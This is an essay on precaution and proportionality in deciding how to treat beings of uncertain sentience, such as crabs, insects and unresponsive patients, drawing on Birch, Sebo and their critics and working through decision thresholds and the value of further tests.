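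For pain, the same formula would make any probability above zero enough, because wrongly affirming that crabs feel pain does the crabs no harm and the right-hand side is therefore zero. Birch avoids this in practice by asking for credible scientific evidence. The formula has this result because he deliberately leaves out the burdens on humans, on the grounds that other people already represent human interests. When the European Union revised its rules on laboratory animals, a scientific panel recommended covering octopuses, squid, crabs and lobsters. The British bioscience industry lobbied against including crabs and lobsters, and the 2010 directive left them out. If the panel had already allowed for the industry's costs, officials would have counted them twice.

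### Reporting a probability instead

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses themselves. As Birch summarises the objection, scientists usually can't foresee the consequences of accepting a hypothesis, and when they can, lawmakers and voters should judge how much those consequences matter.

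Birch answers that animal welfare is a special case. Advisers can measure the consequences of their advice by the welfare of the animals affected, and they can foresee the effects of advice on one regulation more easily than those of a scientific claim in general. The animals also cannot speak for themselves, so someone who understands their needs has to speak for them.

These answers show that a welfare scientist is well placed to judge how bad each error would be for the animals. But she could report that judgement separately from the probability. Suppose she thinks the probability that crabs feel pain is 0.10, but she announces that they do feel pain because 0.10 is enough to justify a cheap rule about stunning. A court trying a cook for cruelty might take her announcement as proof. If she had reported 0.10, the minister and the court could each have applied their own standard.

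Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply, arguing that a scientist who reports 0.10 has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that 0.10 is the right probability. Douglas argues that scientists also make choices that affect the probability long before they report it. One such choice was the strict statistical standard that Bodien and colleagues set for their brain tests. In Birch's more recent framework, experts assess the evidence and the public debates how to respond. *Sentience and society*, a commentary on that framework, makes the related criticism that this division does not take enough account of the values already present in the science.

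Jeffrey's advice is still the better starting point, because the same probability can inform decisions with very different stakes. Since values influence the probability, researchers have reason to show how they reached it. Bodien's team could, for instance, report how many patients pass under a strict standard and how many under a lenient one.

### The decision threshold

Someone with a probability and an estimate of the costs can calculate whether to act. Let p be the probability that a being is sentient. Protecting it costs C either way, and prevents a harm of H if it is sentient.

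| | Cost if sentient | Cost if not sentient |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | C | C |
| Do not protect | H | 0 |

Protecting the being always costs C. Leaving it unprotected has an expected cost of p × H. Protection is therefore better when p × H is greater than C, or:

p > C/H

The decision threshold is C/H. If stunning crabs before cooking them costs 5 units (C) and prevents 100 units of harm if they are sentient (H), the threshold is 5/100 = 0.05. Birch's formula gives the same answer once human costs are included. A false positive wastes 5 units, and a false negative is 95 units worse than stunning would have been, so the odds of sentience must exceed 5/95, which is a probability of 0.05. A minister who puts the probability that crabs are sentient at only 0.10 should still require stunning, because 0.10 is above the threshold.

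H is the harm that protection prevents, which may be less than the total harm the animal suffers. If the stunning equipment works only half the time, H falls to 50 and the threshold rises to 0.10. The threshold also depends on the protective measure. Closing the crab fishery might cost 60 units and prevent the same 100 units of harm, giving a threshold of 0.60. A minister with a credence of 0.3 should then require effective stunning but keep the fishery open, and she can do this without first deciding whether crabs are "sentient for legal purposes".

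By this standard, Wise's cut-off of 0.70 for basic rights is hard to defend as a general rule. It would be right if granting rights required a sacrifice 70 per cent as large as the harm it prevented. But freeing a parrot from a cage and ending the use of a species in medical research probably require very different sacrifices.

The calculation requires someone to measure a fisher's lost income and a crab's pain in the same units, which takes moral as well as technical judgement. It also assumes that a large enough benefit can justify a harm. Someone who believes that a sentient being has a right not to be boiled alive, however much others would benefit, would reject that assumption.

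### Which error is worse

Birch and the philosopher Jeff Sebo both argue that false negatives are generally worse than false positives. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo (2022) says that treating someone as an object is worse than treating something as a subject, although he accepts that the second mistake can also do harm by diverting resources from beings that can suffer.

In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong question whether this is true as a general rule. They discuss Kate Bainbridge, whose story opens Birch's book *The Edge of Sentience*. Her doctors intubated her without sedation for months because they wrongly assumed she was not conscious. Her case is strong evidence for a low threshold for precautions like sedation, but little evidence about precautions that would seriously harm someone else. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong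 imagine a runaway trolley that will kill either your neighbour or a colony of ten million ants. They point out that even if all insects are sentient, the ants' deaths would not necessarily be worse.

They also object that focusing on harm neglects liberty. John Stuart Mill held that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. But if Catholics could ban other forms of worship by claiming to be harmed by them, very little freedom would survive. Mill therefore set aside speculative harms. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong interpret this as another precautionary principle, which protects freedom and requires people who want a restriction to prove their case.

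A lawmaker could protect liberty by including its loss in C, which raises the threshold but still allows a serious enough harm to outweigh that loss. Or she could refuse to restrict anyone until the probability of harm reaches some minimum, however large the harm might be. Her choice matters most when the probability is very small and the possible harm is enormous.

Commenting on Birch's book, the philosopher Żuradzki asks him to justify the priority on avoiding false negatives separately for each area. That seems right, since C and H can differ so much between areas. For patients in intensive care, a false positive might lead to some unnecessary sedation. Żuradzki's *Against the Precautionary Approach to Moral Status* considers laboratory substitutes for living human brains, where a false positive might stop research that would have helped patients.

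### Thresholds and weights

Sebo (2018), in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, compares three principles for treating beings that might be sentient. An incautionary principle permits us to treat them as non-sentient. A precautionary principle requires us to treat them as sentient. An expected value principle requires us to multiply the probability that a being is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were.

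The table applies these principles to a being with a 0.3 probability of sentience and a possible harm of 100. It assumes that anyone following the precautionary principle still weighs the downsides of protecting the being, as they would if they knew it was sentient.

| Principle | Weight given to the harm | If protection costs 5 | If it costs 50 | If it costs 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incautionary | 0 | Need not protect | Need not protect | Need not protect |
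| Expected value | 30 | Protect | Do not protect | Do not protect |
| Precautionary | 100 | Protect | Protect | Do not protect |

Sebo finds the incautionary principle the least plausible. It would permit someone to boil an animal that has a 0.3 probability of being sentient to save a few pence. He concludes that, on either of the other principles, we should treat many beings as having at least partial moral status. He adds that morality would then be more demanding than we might have thought, and that we would more often be clueless about what to do.

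For a decision about whether to protect one kind of being, the expected value principle gives the same answer as the threshold C/H, because both come from comparing p × H with C. The results can differ if a legislature instead sets one threshold for every case and treats every being above it as fully sentient.

Suppose a charity can prevent either 100 units of harm to hens, which have a 0.9 probability of being sentient, or 200 units to crabs, which have a 0.3 probability. Weighted by probability, the harm to the hens counts as 90 units and the harm to the crabs as 60, so the charity should help the hens. If it instead treated any animal above a threshold of 0.2 as certainly sentient, it would compare 100 with 200 and help the crabs. With a threshold of 0.5, it would ignore the crabs, even if it could prevent a thousand times as much harm to them.

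Fixed thresholds are still useful in law, because an inspector needs to know which animals a statute covers. A legislature could use a threshold to decide which animals officials must consider, and let officials use probabilities to set priorities among them. Sebo similarly recommends considering every being with a non-negligible chance of mattering and, other things being equal, giving priority to those more likely to matter.

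In *The Edge of the Moral Circle* (2024), Sebo counts a chance of at least one in a thousand as non-negligible and leaves open whether a being with a one-in-a-million chance deserves any consideration. Sebo says that Birch gives no figure but seems to have a higher one in mind. Sebo uses his very low figure only to decide which beings deserve some consideration. By the threshold formula, a probability of 0.001 justifies a precaution only if its burden is less than a thousandth of the harm it might prevent.

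### Small probabilities and enormous numbers

These questions are harder when very many beings are affected. Sebo reports that people kill trillions of insects a year in insect farms and quadrillions with insecticides. Suppose that, if insects are sentient, an insect's death matters a millionth as much as a human's. A quadrillion (10¹⁵) deaths would then matter as much as a billion human deaths. If banning insecticides would do as much harm as a thousand human deaths, perhaps through lost crops, the threshold for a ban would be 1,000/1,000,000,000, or one in a million. For a fixed C, the threshold C/H approaches zero as H grows.

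The next table compares the two methods for all living insects. It uses the earlier assumptions of 10¹⁹ insects, each with a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, and gives the insects' combined interests as a multiple of those of 8 billion people.

| Probability that insects are sentient | Weighted by probability | Fixed threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 125 | 1,250 |
| 0.001 | 1.25 | 0 |
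| 0.000001 | 0.00125 | 0 |

With a fixed probability threshold, a small change in the evidence could move insects from counting for nothing to counting for over a thousand times as much as humanity. Weighting by probability avoids the jump, but even at a probability of one in a thousand, insects would count for slightly more than all the people in the world.

If either all insects are sentient or none are, a 0.001 probability that they are sentient means a 99.9 per cent chance that none of them feels anything. Someone who made sacrifices for insects based on the probability-weighted figure would very probably be making them for beings with no interests.

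Sebo calls an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's bugging". The name comes from Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a fantastic reward in return. However little you believe him, he can promise a reward large enough to make the expected value of handing it over favourable. Microbes could raise the same problem, because they are so numerous that even a minute chance of sentience might outweigh everything else.

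One argument for ignoring very small probabilities is that we can't estimate them. Nobody has evidence that distinguishes a one-in-a-million chance that bacteria are sentient from a one-in-a-billion chance, but the expected value of protecting them would be a thousand times greater at the first probability. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong add that a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm is too small to justify assuming that the harm will occur. This is a good objection to the precautionary principle as Sebo defines it, but it doesn't apply to an expected value calculation, which already discounts the harm by a factor of a trillion.

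Another argument is that people want their efforts to achieve something. Rethink Priorities' *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* calls this attitude aversion to inefficacy and distinguishes it from aversion to the worst outcomes. Suppose a donor can prevent either 100 units of harm to chickens, which have a 0.9 probability of being sentient, or 1,000 units to shrimp, which have a 0.1 probability. The expected values are 90 and 100, slightly favoring the shrimp. A donor who is averse to inefficacy may still prefer to help the chickens. A donor who most wants to avoid the worst outcome, in which shrimp are sentient and nobody has helped them, has even more reason to choose the shrimp. Both donors might call themselves cautious. Żuradzki wants Birch to distinguish more clearly between these forms of risk aversion because they lead to different policies.

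One objection to ignoring small probabilities is that any cut-off seems arbitrary. It is hard to see why a chance of 0.0011 should count in full and a chance of 0.0009 not at all. We also take small chances seriously in other decisions. For example, few people would board a plane with a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose a government approves 1,000 projects, each with an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing terrible suffering. An official who assessed them separately could dismiss every risk as negligible, but the chance that at least one project causes terrible suffering is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent. Anyone who uses a cut-off should therefore apply it to the combined risk of a whole policy, because otherwise the answer depends on how finely someone divides the policy.

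There may be a better way than a cut-off to deal with the most far-fetched cases. If we have no idea whether a change would help or harm bacteria, supposing they can feel, the tiny chance of helping them is offset by an equally tiny chance of harming them. This reasoning doesn't work when an act would clearly harm a being that can feel, as boiling a crab would if crabs can feel.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that Sebo avoids the more radical conclusions. He writes that he need not devote his life to the microbes in and on his body, but they find his reason unclear. In his work on insect and microbe populations, he relies partly on practical considerations. For example, it may be hard to ensure that insects have good lives, and humans who survive could create far more happy beings later. These considerations could change, so anyone who thinks sacrificing humanity for microbes would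 be wrong in principle would need a different argument.

A cut-off at a one-in-a-thousand probability of sentience would exclude microbes, if theirs is lower, but it would not solve the problem of insects. Sebo says he is very unsure whether insects are sentient. Some male mantises keep mating while the female eats them, which suggests they feel no pain, but flies seem to benefit from human antidepressants. Birch considers all adult insects sentience candidates. Someone who gives insects a probability of 0.1 and still would not sacrifice a person for ten million ants must have a reason other than the cut-off. They may think that ants could feel very little, or that many small harms do not add up to one large one.

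### Choosing with a range

So far each being has had a single probability of sentience. Suppose instead that a minister's advisers can say only that the probability for crabs is between 0.02 and 0.40. With C = 5 and H = 100, the threshold of 0.05 is inside this range, so some probabilities in it favour protection and others don't.

One rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Protecting the crabs costs 5 whatever the probability. Leaving them unprotected has an expected cost of 2 if the probability is 0.02 and 40 if it is 0.40. Protection has the lower worst-case expected cost, so under this rule the minister should protect the crabs.

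She could also minimise her largest possible regret. Regret is the amount by which the expected cost of her choice exceeds that of the best option at a given probability. If she protects the crabs and the right probability was 0.02, she has accepted a cost of 5 to avoid an expected cost of 2, so her regret is 3. If she leaves them unprotected and the right probability was 0.40, her regret is 40 − 5 = 35. This rule also favours protection.

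The rules can disagree when protection is more expensive.

| | C = 5 | C = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst expected cost if she protects | 5 | 30 |
| Worst expected cost if she does not | 40 | 40 |
| Largest regret if she protects | 3 | 28 |
| Largest regret if she does not | 35 | 10 |

At a cost of 30, the minister should protect the crabs if she minimises the worst expected cost, but not if she minimises the largest regret. In a simple choice like this, the first rule is the same as using the top of the range, 0.40, as the probability, and the second is the same as using the midpoint, 0.21. Each rule therefore relies on a single probability, and she might reasonably ask her advisers whether they believe that figure.

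Both rules also depend on where the range ends. If a new adviser persuaded the others to extend it to 0.80, the midpoint would rise to 0.41, and both rules would favour protection at a cost of 30. If the range ran from 0 to 1, following the worst-expected-cost rule would mean treating crabs as certainly sentient, as Sebo's precautionary principle requires. That rule also ignores the bottom of the range, so evidence that lowered it from 0.02 to 0.0001 would make no difference.

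Minimizing regret seems more reasonable when both errors would be serious, because it counts what the minister would lose from either one. The worst-case rule is easier to defend when the harm would be catastrophic and protection would require little sacrifice, but the two rules usually agree in that case.

Some people dislike acting on vague probabilities. According to Rethink Priorities, this attitude favours either helping animals whose sentience is more certain or doing more research on invertebrates. It counts against helping the most abundant wild animals, which Rethink Priorities' *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare* describes as having relatively low and vague probabilities of sentience. Research is an attractive compromise, but it is worth funding only if the results could improve a decision.

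### What another test is worth

Suppose a hospital patient does not respond to commands, and his doctor puts the probability that he is conscious at 0.10. An intensive programme to help him communicate would cost 20 units and would prevent 100 units of harm if he is conscious. The threshold for providing it is 20/100 = 0.20, so without further evidence the hospital should not provide the programme. The expected harm from that decision is 0.10 × 100 = 10 units.

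A perfect test has a 0.10 probability of showing that he is conscious, in which case the hospital would pay 20 for the programme. Otherwise it would pay nothing and do no harm. The test would therefore lower the expected cost from 10 to 0.10 × 20 = 2. The hospital should pay at most the difference, 8 units, for the test.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose the hospital's brain test has a sensitivity of 0.38, the figure from patients who could respond at the bedside, and an assumed specificity of 0.95.

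1. The probability that he is conscious and passes is 0.10 × 0.38 = 0.038. The probability that he is not conscious and passes anyway is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. The total probability of a positive result is 0.083.
2. After a positive result, the probability that he is conscious is 0.038/0.083, or about 0.46. This is above 0.20, so the hospital provides the programme at a cost of 20.
3. After a negative result, the probability is about 0.07, so the hospital doesn't provide it. The probability that he is conscious but fails the test is 0.10 × 0.62 = 0.062, and the harm would then be 100.
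4. The expected cost with the test is 0.083 × 20 + 0.062 × 100 = 7.86. Without the test it was 10, so the test is worth about 2.1.

This test is worth about a quarter as much as a perfect one, mainly because it misses most conscious patients. Its value also depends on its specificity, which Gorenshtein and colleagues have questioned for some EEG methods.

| Specificity | Probability of consciousness after a positive result | Value of the test |
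|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.81 | 2.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.46 | 2.1 |
| 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| 0.77 | 0.16 | 0 |

With a specificity of 0.77, even a positive result leaves the probability below 0.20. The hospital would withhold the programme whatever the result, so the test has no value for this decision, although it provides some evidence.

A test can also be worthless because protection is cheap. If the programme cost only 5 units, the threshold would be 0.05 and the hospital should provide the programme straight away. A negative result on the test with a specificity of 0.95 would lower the probability only to 0.07, which is still above the threshold, so the test could not change the right decision.

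Research on a species is often a better investment than a test on one patient, because the result can inform many decisions. Suppose the figures 0.10, 20 and 100 applied to each tonne of crabs, and a perfect experiment could settle whether crabs are sentient. The experiment would be worth 8 units for one tonne and 8,000 for a thousand tonnes, but would cost the same in both cases. Clatterbuck, a philosopher at Rethink Priorities, suggests that a lack of basic research may explain quite a bit of our uncertainty about invertebrates. If she is right, fairly ordinary experiments could still change some decisions.

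Shiller and colleagues summarize their results in *Introduction to the Digital Consciousness Model (DCM)*. A reader who commented on it argued that when models give very different estimates, the top priority should be research to reduce the uncertainty, rather than action based on best guesses about how to weight the models. That is good advice if someone can design research that would distinguish between the models, but a legislature can protect hens while the research continues.

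### When waiting is a choice

Waiting for better evidence has consequences, though decision-makers often speak of it as neutral. Suppose that crabs have a 0.3 probability of being sentient, that protecting them imposes a burden of 20 units a year, and that leaving them unprotected does 100 units of harm a year if they are sentient. A perfect test will take two years, and the law will apply for ten. The table leaves out the price of the test.

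| Policy | Expected cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Protect them for ten years without testing | 10 × 20 = 200 |
| Leave them unprotected until the result | 2 × 30 + 8 × 0.3 × 20 = 108 |
| Protect them until the result | 2 × 20 + 8 × 0.3 × 20 = 88 |

The test is well worth having, but the minister should protect the crabs until she gets the result. Leaving them unprotected for those two years would be worse by 20 units. If the probability had been 0.10, as for the hospital patient, leaving them unprotected would have been better.

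Waiting is more reasonable when a precaution requires a large, unrecoverable payment. Suppose protection requires equipment that costs 150 units and lasts for the full ten years. Waiting has an expected loss of 30 units for each year without protection, plus 0.3 × 150 = 45 for the chance that the test shows crabs are sentient and the minister then buys the equipment. The total is 75 if the result takes one year, which makes waiting better than buying now, but 195 if it takes five. The two options are equal at three and a half years, so a minister who postpones the purchase needs to know when the result will arrive.

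Waiting for better evidence can protect a being or leave it unprotected, depending on what happens in the meantime. A government that waits for more research on crabs lets cooks go on boiling them alive. A family that waits before ending an unresponsive patient's life support keeps him alive and can still change its mind after another scan, but nobody can reverse his death if support is withdrawn and he dies. If he is conscious and in pain, though, every day of waiting harms him, so his doctors should treat the possible pain while they look for better evidence.

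## Precautionary rules and the test of proportionality

A precautionary rule can shorten disputes about which animals to protect. Without one, a minister might estimate the probability of sentience, the cost of protection and the possible harm separately for each animal. Fishers and animal charities could dispute each estimate, and the animals would usually go unprotected in the meantime. Under a precautionary rule, legislators decide in advance how much evidence triggers it, what officials must do once they have that evidence, and when they must review the decision. An industry that wants crabs left out of the law must then argue that crabs fail the agreed standard, and can't simply point to its costs.

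However, evidence that is strong enough to justify a cheap measure, such as stunning, may be far too weak to justify an expensive one, such as closing a fishery. Most precautionary rules therefore also require the response to be proportionate.

The European Commission allows precautionary measures when scientists have identified a possible danger and evaluated it as fully as they can, but still cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. A measure must be proportional to the level of protection the authorities have chosen, treat comparable cases alike, and be consistent with earlier measures in similar areas. Officials must examine the costs and benefits of both acting and doing nothing. They must also review the measure as the science develops, and be able to make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence. The measure can stay in force for as long as the evidence is inconclusive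 and the risk is too high.

The Commission wants "reasonable grounds for concern" before anyone acts, but a minister can't work out from that phrase how many experiments on crabs are enough. Birch has proposed three different answers since 2017.

### One indicator in one species

*Animal sentience and the precautionary principle* (Birch, 2017) proposes a version of the precautionary principle with a rule for evidence, called BAR, and a rule for action, called ACT. An order of animals passes BAR if sound experiments have found statistically significant evidence of at least one credible indicator of sentience in at least one of its species. Under ACT, legislators should then aim to bring the whole order under animal protection law. Crabs, lobsters and prawns all belong to the order of decapods, so one good experiment on hermit crabs could be enough to protect them all.

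Woodruff (2017) objects in *Scientific uncertainty and the animal sentience precautionary principle* that this bar is too low. The same evidence can fit several theories, and a finding about one species may not hold for the others. Woodruff fears that policy-makers would notice these problems, disregard the whole principle and leave sentient animals unprotected. He recommends requiring more indicators that are independent of one another.

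He has a good argument from chance alone. Suppose researchers run 14 independent experiments on an order of animals that feels nothing, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one gives a significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 per cent, and the rule requires only one.

Judging by the titles of their replies, two other commentators seem to have found the standard too strict in a different way. Browning's is "Anecdotes can be evidence too", and Rachael Brown's is "Not statistically significant, but still scientific".

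Proportionality, which appears in the title of Colin Klein's reply, "Precaution, proportionality and proper commitments", is a weak point of the 2017 rule. ACT has the same result for every order that passes, regardless of how strong the evidence is or how burdensome protection would be. Birch could answer that bringing an animal under a statute need not be very burdensome, because legislators still choose which protections the statute contains.

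### Five criteria out of eight

Birch and his colleagues used a more demanding standard in their 2021 review for the British government. A group of animals passes if the reviewers have high or very high confidence that it meets at least five of the eight criteria.

The list builds on one that Smith and Boyd drew up for vertebrates in 1991. They looked for opioids, a family of painkilling chemicals. The 2021 list accepts any chemical that changes the response to injury, so an invertebrate can meet this criterion without opioids.

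An invented example shows the effect of raising the threshold. Suppose a sentient order has a 0.8 probability of meeting each of the eight criteria and a non-sentient order has a 0.4 probability. Suppose also that the criteria are independent and researchers have tested all of them.

| Criteria required | Sentient orders that pass | Non-sentient orders that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
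| 1 | More than 99.9% | 98% | 1.02 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 68% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 94% | 17% | 5.4 |
| 8 | 17% | 0.07% | 256 |

With these figures, requiring only one criterion would protect almost every order, as Woodruff feared, while requiring all eight would leave five out of six sentient orders unprotected. Requiring five is a reasonable compromise, though the table makes it look better than it is because some criteria overlap. Untested criteria also count as zero, so in practice more sentient orders would miss the threshold.

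### What American law did for birds

Fischer and colleagues say that the five-of-eight threshold has received little defence, and they offer a historical one. Birds clearly met only three of the eight criteria when American law first covered them in 1970, while some insect orders now meet six. The evidence for birds came from a handful of studies, and a 2022 review of six insect orders found more than 250 relevant papers. They argue that if Congress was right to protect birds on such modest evidence, it is hard to object that a threshold of five is too low.

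This argument assumes that the evidence available in 1970 was what justified protecting birds. That is doubtful, because the law left out birds used in research and farming, for what Fischer and colleagues call political reasons. A hen on a farm has the same kind of nervous system as a hen in a zoo, so evidence about sentience cannot explain why the law covered only one. Congress may have protected birds mainly where doing so cost little money.

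Hindsight may also affect our judgement of the decision, which looks wise now that researchers have found much better evidence that birds are sentient. But a decision can turn out well even if the evidence at the time was too weak to justify it.

Fischer and colleagues consider another objection, that people commend the decision because birds were always more likely than insects to be sentient, whatever the experiments had shown by 1970. They reply that doubt about bird sentience was more reasonable then. Behaviourism, which avoided explaining behaviour by inner experience, still strongly influenced psychology, and many scientists thought consciousness required language or a neocortex.

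That reply shows why legislators in 1970 might have started with a low credence. But someone who praises their decision today may think they should have started higher, and the starting point makes a large difference. If a credence of 0.5 was reasonable for birds, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise it to 0.67. A starting credence of 0.05 for cockroaches would rise only to 0.30 on evidence with a ratio of 8, and reaching 0.67 would take a ratio of 38.

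A credence of 0.30 still justifies a precaution that imposes little burden. Fischer and colleagues draw the fairly modest conclusion that society has moral reasons to be careful with at least some insects, even if the law doesn't require it. Their comparison works well against someone who demands far more evidence for insects than for birds and cannot say why.

The 1970 precedent does not show that five is the right threshold, since four would also be stricter than the standard birds met then. The European Union left crabs and lobsters out of its 2010 directive on laboratory animals, and someone who approved of that decision could use it to argue for a higher threshold. We can't rely on precedent to tell us how much evidence is enough, because we would already need a view on that to choose between these precedents.

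### Candidates and investigation priorities

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) replaces his earlier method of counting criteria with two conditions. A being is a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if that evidence is rich enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare and design precautions.

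An investigation priority does not meet this standard, but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions. Birch's candidates include all adult vertebrates, octopuses and squid, adult insects, and the suborder of decapods that contains crabs and lobsters. His investigation priorities include the other decapod suborder, which contains many of the prawns people eat, as well as spiders, snails, insect larvae and nematode worms.

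In the 2017 and 2021 versions, an animal that passed was supposed to come under welfare law. The 2024 version instead requires anyone whose decisions create risks of suffering for a candidate to consider which precautions would be proportionate. Birch adds that governments should reach a decision rather than postpone it indefinitely, and should review it regularly and whenever important new evidence appears. Investigation priorities can also get some protection. Companies that farm them would need a licence and might have to fund research towards a code of good practice.

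Birch applies the same framework to patients with disorders of consciousness. He reports that when specialists rechecked initial diagnoses, they found errors in about 40 per cent of cases. He proposes that doctors treat apparent signs of pain as pain in all these patients, including those diagnosed as having no awareness. He would also have doctors and courts stop distinguishing between the vegetative and minimally conscious states, and consider each patient's abilities and interests instead. For AI, he wants regulation to stay ahead of the technology, although he judged in December 2023 that no language model was yet a candidate, mainly because nobody had a solid test.

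The new version is more flexible than the five-of-eight rule but harder to apply. Two officials can check each other's count of criteria, but they may disagree about what would be irresponsible to ignore. Even "realistic possibility" has more than one meaning. On a scale widely used in the British government, it applies only to probabilities of about 40 per cent or more. Birch thinks that is too high but doesn't give a figure of his own.

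### Four tests for a ban on live boiling

Birch wants experts to decide which beings are candidates, and ordinary citizens to decide which precautions are proportionate. He proposes a panel of about 150 people, chosen at random in a way that reflects the population. Officials would publish a shortlist of options in advance, and interested groups could add feasible ones. The panel would then apply four tests to each option, such as a law against boiling crabs and lobsters without stunning them first. These PARC tests are permissibility in principle, adequacy, reasonable necessity and consistency.

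Under the first test, the panel rejects any measure that would be unacceptable in all circumstances. Lawyers would exclude options that violate absolute human rights, such as freedom from torture or slavery. The panel could also reject a lawful option that departed too far from shared moral values. A law requiring stunning should pass this test because it only restricts how people kill an animal and has public support. OKDIARIO's *Reino Unido prohíbe hervir langostas y pulpos vivos*, a Spanish news report, mentions a poll in which 65 per cent of British people opposed boiling lobsters alive.

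An adequate measure reduces the risk to an acceptable level or, if that is impossible, reduces it as much as any permissible option can. A lobster can take more than two minutes to die in boiling water, as Hedges reports in *The Welsh Government says boiling lobsters alive is wrong*. Stunning probably helps, but it may not be enough. Birch describes experiments by Fregin and Bickmeyer in which a leading commercial stunner caused seizure-like activity in the nervous systems of lobsters and crayfish, which then stopped responding to touch for ten minutes to an hour. When the researchers put stunned crayfish into boiling water, the neural response was much weaker than in unstunned ones but did not disappear.

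Nobody knows what the seizure feels like, if it feels like anything, or whether the animals are unconscious afterwards. Birch therefore recommends stunning the animal, killing it with a blade or spike, which takes up to ten seconds, and only then boiling it. A panel that found the remaining risk of "stun, then boil" unacceptable would have to replace that proposal with this stricter one.

A measure fails the third test, reasonable necessity, if it imposes greater burdens than an adequate response needs. Closing the crab fishery would fail if killing the animals properly made the risk acceptable. The head of the Shellfish Association of Great Britain says a stunner costs about £3,500, according to OKDIARIO. If it lasts ten years, it costs 35 pence per animal for a restaurant that cooks 1,000 a year, but £7 for one that cooks 50. The panel might let small restaurants buy animals that a supplier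 has already killed. It would also have to decide how much training to require. People who slaughter animals in English slaughterhouses need a certificate that takes three months of training. Birch thinks three months could be excessive for crabs, but that one day would not be.

The last test is consistency, which for the Commission means fitting in with earlier measures. Birch thinks this condition favours the status quo, and he would let a panel break with precedent for a good reason. Here the precedents support the law. Switzerland and New Zealand already forbid boiling these animals without stunning them first, and New Zealand has a shellfish industry. *New plans to end carbon dioxide stunning of pigs to prevent suffering* (2026), from the British environment department, Defra, proposes replacing the gas because pigs may panic and struggle to breathe before they lose consciousness. A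 government that takes this much care over how pigs are stunned would need a reason not to require stunning for crabs.

A consistent measure must also not create a risk as serious as the one it removes. The head of the Shellfish Association warned that restaurants might switch to frozen imports, and animals killed abroad could die just as slowly. Home cooks might freeze crabs alive instead, and crabs in a freezer take more than an hour to die and may shed their limbs. The panel could deal with the first risk by applying the same standard to imports, and reduce the second by ending live sales to untrained people, which the 2021 review recommended, according to Plant Based News' *Will The UK Finally Ban Boiling Crabs Alive For Food?*.

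The law on stunning passes the tests after some amendments, but a more expensive measure would reveal a problem with them. Under the third test, the panel compares costs only among measures that are already adequate. If closing the fishery were the only adequate way to protect crabs, closure could pass as necessary even if it cost more than the expected harm. Birch could reply that a panel may accept more risk when reducing it would be ruinous. But the panel would then be considering cost under the second test, which is supposed to be about how much risk is acceptable.

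Birch describes the tests as a procedure for debate, and would let the panel see cost-benefit analyses as long as they aren't used to settle conflicts of values. The threshold formula would be a useful check. The earlier figures for closing the fishery give a threshold of 0.60, so a panel that approves closure should be able to say whether it thinks the probability of sentience is above that, or why it rejects the comparison.

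### The burden of proof

Wise wanted courts to apply precaution. He argued that because many mammals and birds probably have emotions and a sense of self, anyone who wants to harm one should have to prove that it lacks practical autonomy. Cupp replies that courts generally place the burden of proof on whoever wants to change the existing position, and that the burden is likely to be heavier when the change is more disruptive. A claimant must usually show at least that harm is more likely than not. Cupp thinks that presuming every challenge to be right unless someone disproves it "would invite chaos".

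This seems right as a prediction about American judges, and it explains why Wise's reading of the precautionary principle was hard to win with. It is a weaker objection to precaution in legislation. If the probability that crabs are sentient is 0.3, a court that requires more than 0.5 must reject their claim, even if protecting them would cost almost nothing. A legislature can apply a lower standard to cheap measures.

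Legislatures can also shift the burden of proof. Many countries treat new medicines as dangerous until the manufacturer shows they are safe. The European Commission accepts this for products that need approval before sale, and says authorities may do the same for other products, but not as a general rule. Birch's licensing scheme for insect farms would similarly require companies that want to farm animals of uncertain sentience to help pay for finding out how to treat them.

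### The cost to research

Shelley Adamo, a biologist who thinks insects are unlikely to feel pain, has written about the burdens of precaution. Fischer and colleagues cite her when they acknowledge that precautionary measures take money and time and mean giving up other opportunities. These burdens could be considerable in a laboratory that uses thousands of flies. If every experiment needed approval from an ethics committee, some useful research would probably never happen.

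Fischer and colleagues reply, in line with the threshold formula, that a full system of review needs stronger evidence than an easy precaution, such as anaesthetising a fly before dissecting it. They add that a sceptic about insect pain can still take precautions, as Adamo reports doing in her laboratory.

Legal protection for animals is often less of a burden than people expect. Chickens have some basic protections, yet farmers still keep them in enormous numbers and at very high densities. This should reassure insect farmers, but it also suggests that making it easy for animals to qualify for protection may do little for those that qualify.

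### Whose attitude to risk counts

People who agree on the probabilities may still disagree about how cautious to be. Żuradzki raised this problem in a 2026 commentary on Birch's book, with the subtitle "Which risks, Whose attitudes?" Birch says the panel should judge by the population's shared values and attitudes to risk. He rejects leaving the decision to ethicists because he sees no reason to think they are experts on how much weight conflicting values deserve.

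Letting a panel choose the level of risk works best when its members also face that risk, as drivers do when they accept the chance of an accident. In decisions about boiling crabs, the crabs bear the risk, and the panel's members may want to eat them. Birch distinguishes the risks we accept for ourselves from those we impose on others, but he thinks a democracy should settle moral conflicts over both. A panel can add patients' families or fishers when a decision affects them, but crabs could only be represented by someone else, such as a person who knows about crab welfare.

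Żuradzki also wants Birch to explain more fully how one framework produces different recommendations in different cases. Birch counts both octopuses and adult insects as candidates, for example, but he would ban octopus farms and license insect farms. His reason is that octopus farming is very unlikely ever to meet reasonable standards of welfare and humane slaughter. But the four tests do not determine how high those standards should be, and a panel with lower standards might license octopus farms too.

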